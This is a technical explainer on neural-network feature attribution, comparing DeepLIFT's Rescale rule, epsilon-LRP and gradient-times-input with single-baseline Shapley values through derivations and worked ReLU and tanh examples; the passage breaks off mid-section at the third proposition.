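# DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient-times-input as approximations to Shapley values

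## Attributions, baselines and the Shapley value of a network input

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a patient's age) a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and gradient-times-input are attribution methods for neural networks. They work backward through the layers from the output and need little computation, because one backward pass produces the attributions of all the features. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, divides up the same output but takes far more computation, because it averages each feature's effect as features are switched on in every possible order. Researchers often present the three methods as approximations to the Shapley value. How good the approximation is depends on the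 network, the input and the baseline input used for comparison.

### The network

Each unit in a feed-forward neural network performs two operations. It first applies an affine map, multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products and a constant called the bias. The result, $z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, is the unit's pre-activation. An activation function then turns $z$ into the unit's output. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, up to the last layer. Attribution methods explain one output number at a time, such as the network's score for "cat". Below, $f$ is the function from input features to that number.

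Three activation functions are common. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is zero for negative $z$ and equals $z$ otherwise. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 when $z$ is very negative, crosses 0.5 at $z = 0$ and levels off just below 1. Tanh has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. Two affine maps in a row are equivalent to a single affine map, so in a plain network of this kind the activation functions are the only source of nonlinearity and of difficulty in assigning credit.

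### Baselines and hybrid inputs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces the need for a comparison to the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they implicitly contrast it with the case where it was absent. A network has no built-in way to represent an absent feature, because it needs a value for every feature. The usual remedy is a second input, the baseline, whose values stand for "feature absent". *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the main DeepLIFT paper, calls it the reference. The paper uses an all-zero image for handwritten digits, because zero is the background colour, and the expected frequencies of A, C, G and T for DNA sequences.

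The choice of baseline matters because a feature whose actual value equals its baseline value gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, since replacing one with the other changes nothing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that an all-zero baseline can mislead because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Suppose a linear model uses a yes/no variable and codes "no" as 0. Against a zero baseline, the variable gets no credit or blame for a person whose value is "no". Swapping the two codes changes that, even though every prediction stays the same. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained an image classifier against an all-black baseline and found that dark pixels received very little credit, even where they looked important. Their remedy was to average the attributions over many baselines.

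A hybrid input takes some features from an example $x$ and the rest from a baseline $x'$. The Shapley value depends on all such inputs, which Chen and colleagues call spliced samples. For an image classifier with a black baseline, a hybrid input is the original picture with some pixels blacked out. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that some hybrid inputs look like nothing the network saw in training, and they speculate that this could produce artifacts in any attribution that depends on them.

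### Gradient-times-input

The simplest backward method starts from what people already do with linear models. There, the product of a coefficient and a feature's value is a natural measure of what the feature adds to the prediction. A neural network has no single coefficient per feature, but it does have a partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes as that feature alone changes slightly. Gradient-times-input multiplies the two:

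$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the partial derivatives in one backward pass. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) read the product of gradient and input as a first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The formula therefore has an implicit baseline of zero. For any other baseline $x'$, the natural counterpart replaces $x_i$ with $x_i - x'_i$, and the 2017 DeepLIFT paper used that version in its DNA experiments.

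The formula uses the function's slope only at the example, so the function's behavior between the example and the baseline does not affect the result.

### The Shapley value with a single baseline

The Shapley value instead uses every hybrid input. Starting at the baseline, we switch the features to their actual values one by one, in some order. When we switch a feature, the resulting change in the output is that feature's contribution in that order. The feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders.

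A one-unit network is enough to see how this works. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

with example $(2, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. Two features give four inputs to evaluate, counting the baseline and the example:

| Features switched on | Input | Pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| first | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| second | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| both | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |

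If the first feature goes first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2, so each feature contributes 1. If the second feature goes first, the output stays at 0 and then rises to 2, so the second feature contributes 0 and the first contributes 2. Averaging over the two orders gives the first feature (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and the second (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

Gradient-times-input gives different attributions. At $(2, 1)$ the pre-activation is positive, so the ReLU has slope 1 and both partial derivatives equal 1. The attributions are therefore 2 and 1. Their sum is 3, which exceeds the output of 2 by 1 because the method ignores the bias of −1.

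For $n$ features, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, state the definition as follows. Let $N$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the output of $f$ on the hybrid input that takes the features in $S$ from the example and the others from the baseline. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

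The bracket is the effect of switching on feature $i$ when exactly the features in $S$ are already on. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which that happens, since the features in $S$ can come before $i$ in $|S|!$ arrangements and the remaining ones can follow it in $(n-|S|-1)!$. With two features, both weights are 1/2, as in the example. Other definitions of $v$, notably ones that average over a distribution of values for the absent features, can give very different attributions for the same model. From here on, "Shapley value" means the single-baseline kind.

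An input's contribution can be negative in some orderings even when its Shapley value is positive. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses the example of a sickness score that is 0 with no symptoms, 5 with either fever or cough alone, and 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, compared with a baseline patient who has neither, the first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3. Each symptom comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is the average of 5 and −3, which is 1.

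### Efficiency, and what it leaves open

In both examples the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output: 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 − 0, and 1 + 1 = 2 − 0. This property is efficiency:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The Shapley values of the inputs sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ because the successive changes in any single order lead from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$, and averaging over orders preserves their sum. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta, Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

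Efficiency is a weak requirement. Giving all 2 units of credit to the first feature of the ReLU example would satisfy it, and so would a split of 5 and −3. The Shapley value has further properties: a feature that the function ignores gets zero, and two interchangeable features with equal values in the example and equal values in the baseline get equal credit. Even these do not single it out. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to example, and it has these properties too. Yet for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the example $(1, 3)$, it gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Its inventors thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the similar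 case $(5, 1)$. That is a slip. The minimum stays at 0 until both features are on, so their own formula gives one half each.)

Disagreeing with the Shapley value does not by itself make an attribution method wrong. But if its designers recommend it as an approximation to the Shapley value, they have accepted that value as the standard, and the size of the disagreement is a fair measure of the method's error.

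### The cost of the exact value

Each feature takes its value from either the example or the baseline, so $n$ features yield $2^n$ hybrid inputs, counting the example and the baseline themselves. Every term in the Shapley formula uses the difference between the network's outputs on two of these inputs. Without some knowledge of the function's structure, computing the exact values requires evaluating all of them. Twenty features require about a million evaluations, and a 100 × 100 image, with each pixel as a feature, requires about $10^{3010}$. The standard alternative is to sample feature orders at random, but each order still takes about $n$ evaluations, and the result is an estimate.

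Some models have structure that makes exact Shapley values easier to compute. In a linear function, a feature contributes its coefficient times its distance from the baseline, whatever order the features are added in, so there is no need to enumerate the orders. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that exact values can also be computed in polynomial time for decision trees. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact single-baseline Shapley values for sigmoid networks in general unless P equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

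That result describes the worst case, and exact values can be much easier to compute for particular networks. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) adapted tools from neural network verification, which can bound a network's output over a whole family of hybrid inputs at once. On tabular data, an optimized brute-force program ran out of GPU memory beyond $2^{20}$ feature subsets. The new algorithm computed exact values with up to $2^{25}$ subsets, and for one dataset with $2^{60}$ it bounded the values to within 10% of the network's output. For a small digit classifier with a zero baseline and the image cut into 64 blocks, it found the exact values in 34 seconds, despite $2^{64}$ possible hybrids, because the output was constant across many of them. It still failed on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. Checking faster methods against exact values is now feasible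 for moderately sized problems, but computing exact values for raw pixels is still far from routine.

### How the fast methods arrived

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP, the first of these methods, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP treats the network's output as "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer to the pixels, conserving the total at each step. They did not mention Shapley values. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT in a 2016 preprint, replacing derivatives with multipliers, a finite-difference counterpart measured from a baseline. In November of that year, Lundberg and Lee (2016) linked DeepLIFT to game theory in a short workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, which described its scores as Shapley-type values for a linearized version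 of the network. Shrikumar and colleagues adopted this interpretation in the 2017 paper that superseded their preprint, describing DeepLIFT as "a fast approximation of the Shapely [sic] values" and adding a new rule to improve the approximation. Also in 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a framework that treats a group of attribution methods as estimates of Shapley values. With it they introduced Deep SHAP, which feeds the Shapley values of single network components through DeepLIFT's backward pass.

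The claims connecting these methods differ in strength. Some are exact identities between algorithms that hold for every network of a stated type. Others hold only under special conditions. For example, Lundberg and Lee equate LRP with DeepLIFT when every unit's baseline activation is zero, which is true of a ReLU network with no biases and an all-zero baseline. The link to the Shapley value is looser still, because Lundberg and Lee derive it by assuming that the deep model is linear, and a network with nonlinear activation functions is not. In the small ReLU example, gradient-times-input gave 2 and 1 from one backward pass, while the Shapley values, computed from four evaluations, were 1.5 and 0.5. The remaining question is when one backward pass gives the same values as $2^n$ evaluations.

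## DeepLIFT multipliers and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the example and the baseline, then distributes the difference between the two outputs back through the layers. The credit must add up to that difference at every layer, which rules out mismatches like the one above, where gradient-times-input gave 3 units of credit for an output of 2.

### Differences, contributions and multipliers

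After the two forward passes, every unit has two activations: $x$ for the example and $x^0$ for the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues call the gap, $\Delta x = x - x^0$, the unit's difference-from-reference. Now take a target $t$, usually the network's output, and a layer of units $x_1, \dots, x_n$ whose activations together determine it. DeepLIFT splits $\Delta t$ into one contribution per unit, subject to

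$$\sum_i C_{x_i \to t} = \Delta t.$$

This is the efficiency property again, now applied to hidden layers as well as input features. An input feature's contribution to the output is its attribution. A negative attribution means the feature lowered the output relative to the baseline output. Such a feature can still be important, as the documentation of the Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT* software notes; unimportant features have attributions near zero.

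A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that earned it:

$$m_{x_i \to t} = \frac{C_{x_i \to t}}{\Delta x_i}.$$

If a neuron's activation is 4 above its baseline and DeepLIFT credits it with 2 of the target's rise, its multiplier is 2/4, or 1/2. Like a partial derivative, the multiplier is a ratio of changes, but it covers the whole distance from baseline to example rather than an infinitesimal change around one point.

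### The chain rule for multipliers

Suppose that inputs $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which feed the target $t$, and that we know the multipliers for each of the two steps. DeepLIFT multiplies them along each path and adds up the paths:

$$m_{x_i \to t} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to t}.$$

To see that this preserves efficiency, multiply both sides by $\Delta x_i$, sum over $i$ and change the order of summation:

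$$\sum_i m_{x_i \to t}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j \to t} \Bigl(\sum_i m_{x_i \to y_j}\,\Delta x_i\Bigr) = \sum_j m_{y_j \to t}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta t.$$

The second equality holds because the contributions to each $y_j$ add up to $\Delta y_j$, and the third because the contributions to $t$ add up to $\Delta t$. Repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to a network of any depth. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), which adapts DeepLIFT to the image-recognition model VMamba, proves the same for networks whose paths branch and rejoin. The proof requires summing the multipliers from all the operations that use a variable before propagating them further back.

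The formula looks like the chain rule of calculus, and ordinary backpropagation can compute it. But it is a definition rather than a theorem about derivatives, and other definitions would also make the contributions sum to the output's difference from its reference value. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues derived the formula from the assumption that a unit receives credit through each unit it feeds, in proportion to its share of that unit's difference from reference.

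The proof also works for any local rule whose contributions add up, even one that splits the credit badly. Kakati and Puhan therefore describe efficiency as an accounting property that does not establish causal validity. When they intervened on parts of VMamba, the effects were not additive, even though the attributions were.

### The Linear rule and the Rescale rule

Plain feed-forward networks need only two local rules, one for affine maps and one for activation functions. For an affine map $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, subtracting the baseline pass from the example pass gives

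$$\Delta z = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i.$$

The bias is the same in both passes, so it cancels. The Linear rule assigns each input the contribution $w_i \Delta x_i$, so the multiplier is the weight $w_i$. These contributions are the exact Shapley values, as they are for any linear function. The rule applies to fully connected and convolutional layers.

An activation function $y = g(z)$ has a single input, and efficiency then leaves no choice: $\Delta z$ must get credit for all of $\Delta y$. The Rescale rule therefore sets

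$$m_{z \to y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{g(z) - g(z^0)}{z - z^0}.$$

On a graph of $g$, the Rescale multiplier is the slope of the secant, the straight line joining the baseline point $(z^0, g(z^0))$ to the actual point $(z, g(z))$. Backpropagation instead uses the slope of the tangent at the actual point. For tanh with $z^0 = 0$ and $z = 2$, the output rises from 0 to 0.964, so the secant has slope 0.482, while the tangent at 2 has slope 0.071.

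For a ReLU, the multiplier is 1 if both pre-activations are positive and 0 if both are negative. If one is positive and the other negative, the secant spans the bend at zero and the multiplier lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Efficiency settles how much credit $\Delta z$ gets, but not how the inputs behind $z$ should share it. Chaining the two rules gives input $i$ the contribution

$$w_i\,\Delta x_i \cdot \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z},$$

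so each input's share of $\Delta y$ equals its share of $\Delta z$. This is where a departure from the Shapley value can enter. If one input is large enough to activate a ReLU alone and another is not, the order in which they switch on matters to the Shapley value. The Rescale rule applies the same rate to both.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies secant slopes to language models. It compares a prompt with a copy in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each word piece under study. The method also takes two forward runs and one backward pass, but it needs additional rules for attention, which multiplies quantities together.

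### When the two points are close

As $z$ approaches $z^0$, the multiplier, which is the slope of the secant, tends to the derivative $g'(z^0)$ if that derivative exists. For tanh with a baseline pre-activation of 0, where the derivative is 1, the multiplier is 0.762 at $z = 1$ and 0.997 at $z = 0.1$.

Dividing one tiny difference by another magnifies rounding errors, and the ratio is undefined when the denominator is zero. Implementations switch to the derivative in these cases. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, does so when $|\Delta z|$ is below $10^{-10}$ and lets users change the threshold to suit their model's numerical precision. The genomics library tangermeme switches at $10^{-6}$, according to its *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*. The effect on efficiency is negligible because, for a ReLU, the discrepancy at one unit cannot exceed $|\Delta z|$.

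The choice of substitute can still greatly affect individual attributions. Suppose that one input raises a ReLU's pre-activation by 3 and another lowers it by 3, so that it stays at 5. Then $\Delta z = 0$ and the unit's output does not change. The derivative at 5 is 1, so the inputs receive contributions of 3 and −3. A multiplier of 0 would give both inputs contributions of 0 and would also satisfy efficiency.

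### A ReLU with a threshold

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the advantage over gradients with one input and a bias of −10:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10), \qquad x^0 = 0.$$

Just above the threshold, at $x = 10 + \epsilon$ for a small positive $\epsilon$, the output is $\epsilon$ and the slope is 1, so gradient-times-input attributes $10 + \epsilon$ to the input. The bias must then receive −10 for the attributions to sum to the output. Just below the threshold, the slope and the input's attribution are both 0. Increasing $x$ from 9.9 to 10.1 therefore raises the output by 0.1 and the input's attribution by 10.1.

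With DeepLIFT, the pre-activation goes from −10 at the baseline to $\epsilon$ at the example, a difference of $10 + \epsilon$, while the output rises by $\epsilon$. The multiplier and the attribution are

$$m = \frac{\epsilon}{10 + \epsilon}, \qquad C = (10 + \epsilon) \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{10 + \epsilon} = \epsilon.$$

The attribution now grows smoothly from zero along with the output. It also equals the Shapley value, but any efficient method would give that value here, because the only feature has to receive the whole difference.

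The problem appeared in the same paper's experiments on simulated DNA. The researchers planted short patterns that two regulatory proteins bind to, and trained a network to recognise them. Gradient-times-input scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength but differed little among stronger matches, so a weak match could score too high. DeepLIFT's scores rose more gradually. On handwritten digits, gradient-times-input did about as well as integrated gradients, which handles thresholds properly, so the researchers inferred that the problem is uncommon on that task.

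The Rescale rule removes the jumps in attribution that come from biases, but other jumps remain. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with a zero baseline, the baseline pre-activation is 0, exactly where the ReLU bends. At $(3, 2.9)$ the multiplier is 1 and the attributions are 3 and −2.9. At $(3, 3.1)$ the multiplier and both attributions are 0, although the output has fallen only from 0.1 to 0.

### A two-layer network, step by step

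The following network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1), \quad y = 3h_1 - 4h_2 + 5.$$

The unit $h_1$ is the one-unit network from the previous section. As there, the example is $(2, 1)$ and the baseline is $(0, 0)$. The two forward passes give these values, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the hidden pre-activations:

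| Quantity | Baseline | Example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $z_2$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y$ | 1 | 11 | 10 |

The backward pass has to distribute the output difference of 10:

1. By the Linear rule, the multipliers from the hidden units to the output are the output weights, 3 for $h_1$ and −4 for $h_2$.
2. By the Rescale rule, the ReLU multipliers are 2/3 for $h_1$ and (−1)/(−2) = 1/2 for $h_2$. Chaining gives 3 × 2/3 = 2 from $z_1$ to the output and −4 × 1/2 = −2 from $z_2$ to the output.
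3. The input $x_1$ feeds $z_1$ with weight 1 and $z_2$ with weight −1, so its multiplier is 2 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 4. The input $x_2$ feeds only $z_1$, with weight 1, so its multiplier is 2.
4. Multiplying by the input differences gives attributions of 4 × 2 = 8 for $x_1$ and 2 × 1 = 2 for $x_2$.

The DeepLIFT contributions add up to 10, as the proof requires. Gradient-times-input gives 6 and 3, which add up to 9. It leaves out the effect of $h_2$ because that unit is inactive at the example and has a slope of zero there. DeepLIFT includes this effect because it compares the example with the baseline, where $h_2$ was active. The change in $x_1$ switched $h_2$ off, which raised the output by 4.

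The Shapley values are 8.5 and 1.5, from outputs of 1, 8, 1 and 11 on the inputs $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$. DeepLIFT's attributions are closer to these values than those of gradient-times-input, but do not equal them. The difference comes entirely from $h_1$, since $h_2$ has only one input. Rescale splits the rise of 2 in $h_1$ into 4/3 and 2/3, in proportion to the inputs' effects on $z_1$, whereas the Shapley split is 1.5 and 0.5. The output weight of 3 triples this gap.

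### Biases and hidden baselines

Biases do not appear in the backward pass, so they receive no credit. They contribute to the baseline output, which DeepLIFT does not distribute. When the baseline is all zeros, the biases alone produce that output, which here is $-4 \times 1 + 5 = 1$. Biases also affect the features' attributions indirectly, because they shift where the baseline and actual pre-activations lie on the activation curve. If the bias inside $h_1$ were 0 instead of −1, the pre-activation of $h_1$ would rise from 0 to 3 and its multiplier would be 1 instead of 2/3.

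The user chooses a baseline only for the input. Running this baseline through the network gives every hidden unit's baseline activation, which may be nonzero even when the input baseline is zero. In the example, $h_2$ has a baseline activation of 1. Assuming 0 instead would make the difference at that unit zero, so no credit would pass through it and the total would be 6 instead of 10.

Captum gets these activations by stacking the example and the baseline into a single batch. It then runs ordinary backpropagation with $\Delta y / \Delta z$ in place of each activation function's derivative, and multiplies the result by the input differences. According to the Kundaje Lab documentation, two other widely used programs, DeepExplain and DeepSHAP's implementation, are identical to DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule on networks made of linear layers, convolutions and one-input activation functions.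 This identity between the algorithms is exact and holds for any biases and baseline.

Efficiency can be used to test such software. The sum of the attributions minus the output difference, which Captum calls the convergence delta, should be zero up to rounding. In a tangermeme test on a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA, using 20 baselines, the gaps for one output were below $2 \times 10^{-7}$. For another output they ranged from 0.66 to 1.40, because a custom nonlinear layer had not been registered and the software used ordinary gradients for it. Registering the layer reduced the gaps to about $10^{-7}$. The test detects such coding errors, but not a poor split such as the one at $h_1$.

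### How the baseline changes the answer

If the baseline of the two-layer network moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, both hidden pre-activations are 0 at the baseline and the baseline output is 5, which leaves a difference of 6 to distribute. The ReLU multiplier for $h_1$ becomes 1, since $z_1$ and $h_1$ both rise from 0 to 2. The multiplier for $h_2$ becomes 0, since that unit is inactive in both passes. Both inputs have a multiplier of 3 and differ from the baseline by 1, so each gets an attribution of 3.

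The attribution of $x_1$ has fallen from 8 to 3, partly because $x_1$ is now closer to its baseline. But the attribution of $x_2$ has risen from 2 to 3, although neither its baseline nor its actual value has changed. The new baseline for $x_1$ puts $h_1$ at its threshold, so all of $x_2$'s effect on $z_1$ now reaches the output. A feature's attribution can therefore depend on the baselines of all the other features. Its Shapley value can too, and that of $x_2$ rises from 1.5 to 3.

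Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, call the baseline DeepLIFT's only crucial setting besides the rule for nonlinearities. Captum uses a baseline of zero by default. In its documentation, the Kundaje Lab describes finding the best baseline as an open problem and advises keeping the properties that are not of interest and scrambling those that are. For DNA, the lab shuffles the input sequence several times and averages the attributions over the shuffled versions. For a classifier of small colour photographs, using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline made the outlines of objects stand out. A black image gave more confusing results, possibly because the attributions also reflected colour.

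*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes a similar change for network traffic classifiers. It keeps the Rescale rule but replaces the all-zero baseline with an observed record, chosen with the classifier's decision boundary in mind. The attributions then explain a different output difference, so a disagreement with the zero-baseline version does not mean either calculation is wrong. Measuring how well DeepLIFT approximates the Shapley value requires using the same baseline for both.

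## When epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and gradient-times-input give the same numbers

LRP runs the network once, on the example, and passes the whole output back toward the inputs, without needing a baseline from the user. In a ReLU network, its basic rule, epsilon-LRP, gives the same attributions as gradient-times-input when epsilon is negligible. If the network also has no biases and DeepLIFT's baseline is all zeros, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives those attributions too.

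### The epsilon-LRP rule

In LRP, the credit assigned to a unit is its relevance. The output unit being explained starts with relevance equal to its own value, and the other output units start with zero. Now take any unit $j$ with pre-activation $z_j = \sum_i w_{ij}x_i + b_j$ and relevance $R_j$. Epsilon-LRP, one of several rules from Bach and colleagues, divides $R_j$ among the units that feed $j$ in proportion to their weighted activations $w_{ij}x_i$. A unit $i$ that feeds several units collects a share from each:

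$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}x_i}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero, with $\mathrm{sign}(0)$ taken as 1. Activation functions pass relevance through unchanged, so a unit's output and its pre-activation have the same relevance.

As an example, take a single unit with two features, $a$ and $b$, and a bias of −3:

$$f(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 3), \qquad a = 2,\ b = 1.$$

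The weighted inputs are 4 and 1, so the pre-activation is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 and the output is also 2. With $\epsilon$ negligible, $a$ gets 4/2 of the relevance of 2, which is 4, and $b$ gets 1/2, which is 1. The bias is part of the denominator, so it also gets a share, −3/2 of 2, which is −3. The three shares add up to the output, but the bias's share isn't assigned to any feature.

Gradient-times-input also gives 4 and 1. The ReLU is active, so the partial derivatives are the weights 2 and 1, and multiplying them by the feature values 2 and 1 gives the attributions.

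### Why the two methods agree in ReLU networks

Shrikumar and colleagues published the argument in their 2016 preprint. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues wrote it out as an induction over layers in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016), treating each bias as the weight of an extra input whose activation is always 1.

Suppose that inputs $x_i$ feed hidden units $x_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$, which feed a linear output $y$ through weights $w_j$. Set $\epsilon$ to zero. The output starts with relevance $y$, so hidden unit $j$ gets

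$$R_j = \frac{w_j x_j}{y}\,y = w_j x_j.$$

The output value has cancelled. One layer further down,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}x_i}{z_j}\,w_j x_j.$$

If hidden unit $j$ is active, then $x_j = z_j$ and these two cancel as well, leaving $x_i w_{ij} w_j$. If it is inactive, then $x_j = 0$ and the term vanishes. The sum therefore reduces to

$$R_i = x_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}w_j = x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}.$$

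In a deeper network, the same cancellation happens at every layer. If $R_j = x_j\,\partial y/\partial x_j$ holds for one layer, dividing by $z_j$ cancels $x_j$ for each active unit, so the formula also holds for the layer below. It also holds through max-pooling, which outputs the largest of its inputs, because both methods assign all the credit to that input.

The two-layer network from the DeepLIFT section shows what happens to the biases. Its output at $(2, 1)$ is 11. Going back one layer, LRP assigns 6 to $h_1$, nothing to the inactive $h_2$ and 5 to the output bias. It then divides the 6 at $h_1$ into 6 for $x_1$, 3 for $x_2$ and −3 for the bias of $h_1$. The features get 6 and 3, the same as with gradient-times-input, and the biases get the remaining 2.

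LRP therefore shares the weaknesses of gradient-times-input in these networks, including an implicit baseline of zero and jumps at thresholds. Kindermans and colleagues observed that LRP maps of handwritten digits looked crisp partly because the background pixels were zero, and an input of zero gets no relevance whatever its weight. When they added random noise to the images, the background was no longer zero and the maps deteriorated.

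### The conditions for the identity

The proof needs four things:

1. Each activation function must pass through the origin and be linear on either side of it, so that $f(z)/z$ equals the slope. ReLU and its leaky variants, which have a small slope for negative $z$, qualify. The 2016 preprint states the result for piecewise-linear activations generally, which is too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 outputs 6 when $z = 12$, so LRP passes back a factor of 6/12, but the slope there is 0.
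2. The denominator must include the bias. Without it, the single-unit example above would give 4/5 and 1/5 of the output, or 1.6 and 0.4.
3. The stabilizer $\epsilon$ must be negligible.
4. Relevance must start at the value that enters the final softmax or sigmoid. (A softmax converts class scores into probabilities that add up to 1.) If LRP starts from a probability $p$ but the first division uses the score $y$, the two do not cancel, and every attribution comes out multiplied by $p/y$. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at $y = 0$, where this factor is infinite.

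Under these conditions the identity is exact for all weights, biases and examples. It is also useful in practice, because computing the gradient does not require dividing by $z_j$ and so needs no stabilizer.

### When epsilon is not negligible

Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, worked out what a larger $\epsilon$ does in a ReLU network. The method remains a product of the input and a gradient, but the slope of 1 at each active ReLU becomes

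$$\frac{z}{z + \epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a unit with an activation of 2 passes back 99.5% of the signal it receives, while one with an activation of 0.01 passes back half. These factors multiply along each path, so a path through several weakly active units loses most of its credit. In the single-unit example, $\epsilon = 0.5$ would change the attributions from 4 and 1 to 3.2 and 0.8. The bias would get −2.4, and the remaining 0.4 of the output would go to the stabilizer.

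Researchers disagree about whether this damping helps. Bassi and colleagues regard it as noise removal. They train image classifiers to ignore backgrounds by penalizing relevance there, and they tested this on photographs of 120 dog breeds in which a number planted in the background gave away the breed. A version that penalized gradient-times-input barely learned the task, scoring 0.55 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Three versions that used epsilon-LRP scored between 0.80 and 0.91, although one of them also used a second LRP rule. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) counts the stabilizer as a drawback because its value is rather arbitrary and it may add noise or dampen the explanation.

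The two views are compatible, because a map can be easier to train on without explaining the output more accurately. For the comparison with Shapley values, a large $\epsilon$ is a drawback because part of the output disappears from the attributions for a reason unrelated to the function the network computes.

### One backward pass, three slopes

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, fitted all three methods into one formula. An ordinary partial derivative is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the activation functions' slopes along the way. They replaced the slope $f'(z)$ with a general function $g(z)$:

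$$\frac{\partial^g y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Bigl(\prod w\Bigr)\Bigl(\prod g(z)\Bigr).$$

The methods differ in their choice of $g$ and in what they multiply the result by:

| Method | $g(z)$ | Multiplied by | Line on the graph of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | $f'(z)$ | $x_i$ | tangent at the actual point |
| Epsilon-LRP | $f(z)/z$ | $x_i$ | from the origin to the actual point |
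| DeepLIFT, Rescale | $\dfrac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}$ | $x_i - x_i^0$ | from the baseline point to the actual point |

For the tanh unit at $z = 2$ in the DeepLIFT section, the first two slopes are 0.071 and 0.482. If the unit has a bias of 1 and its inputs are all zero at the baseline, then $z^0 = 1$ and the Rescale slope is 0.202. Inside the network, the methods differ only in which of these three slopes they use.

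Proposition 1 covers the second row of the table: with $\epsilon$ negligible, epsilon-LRP equals the input times the modified derivative with $g(z) = f(z)/z$. The proof is the cancellation argument again, for an activation function that need not be a ReLU. The ratio $x_j/z_j$ no longer equals 1 or 0, so it stays in the formula as $f(z_j)/z_j$. (The rule as printed in the paper puts the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input. The proof correctly adds it once.)

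Proposition 2 is the corresponding result for DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT's chain rule for multipliers already sums over paths, so only the local factors need checking. These are the weights, from the Linear rule, and the secant slope, from the Rescale rule. For pooling operations, Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient, as the public DeepLIFT code did at the time.

Proposition 3 has two parts, and each follows from comparing two entries in the table:

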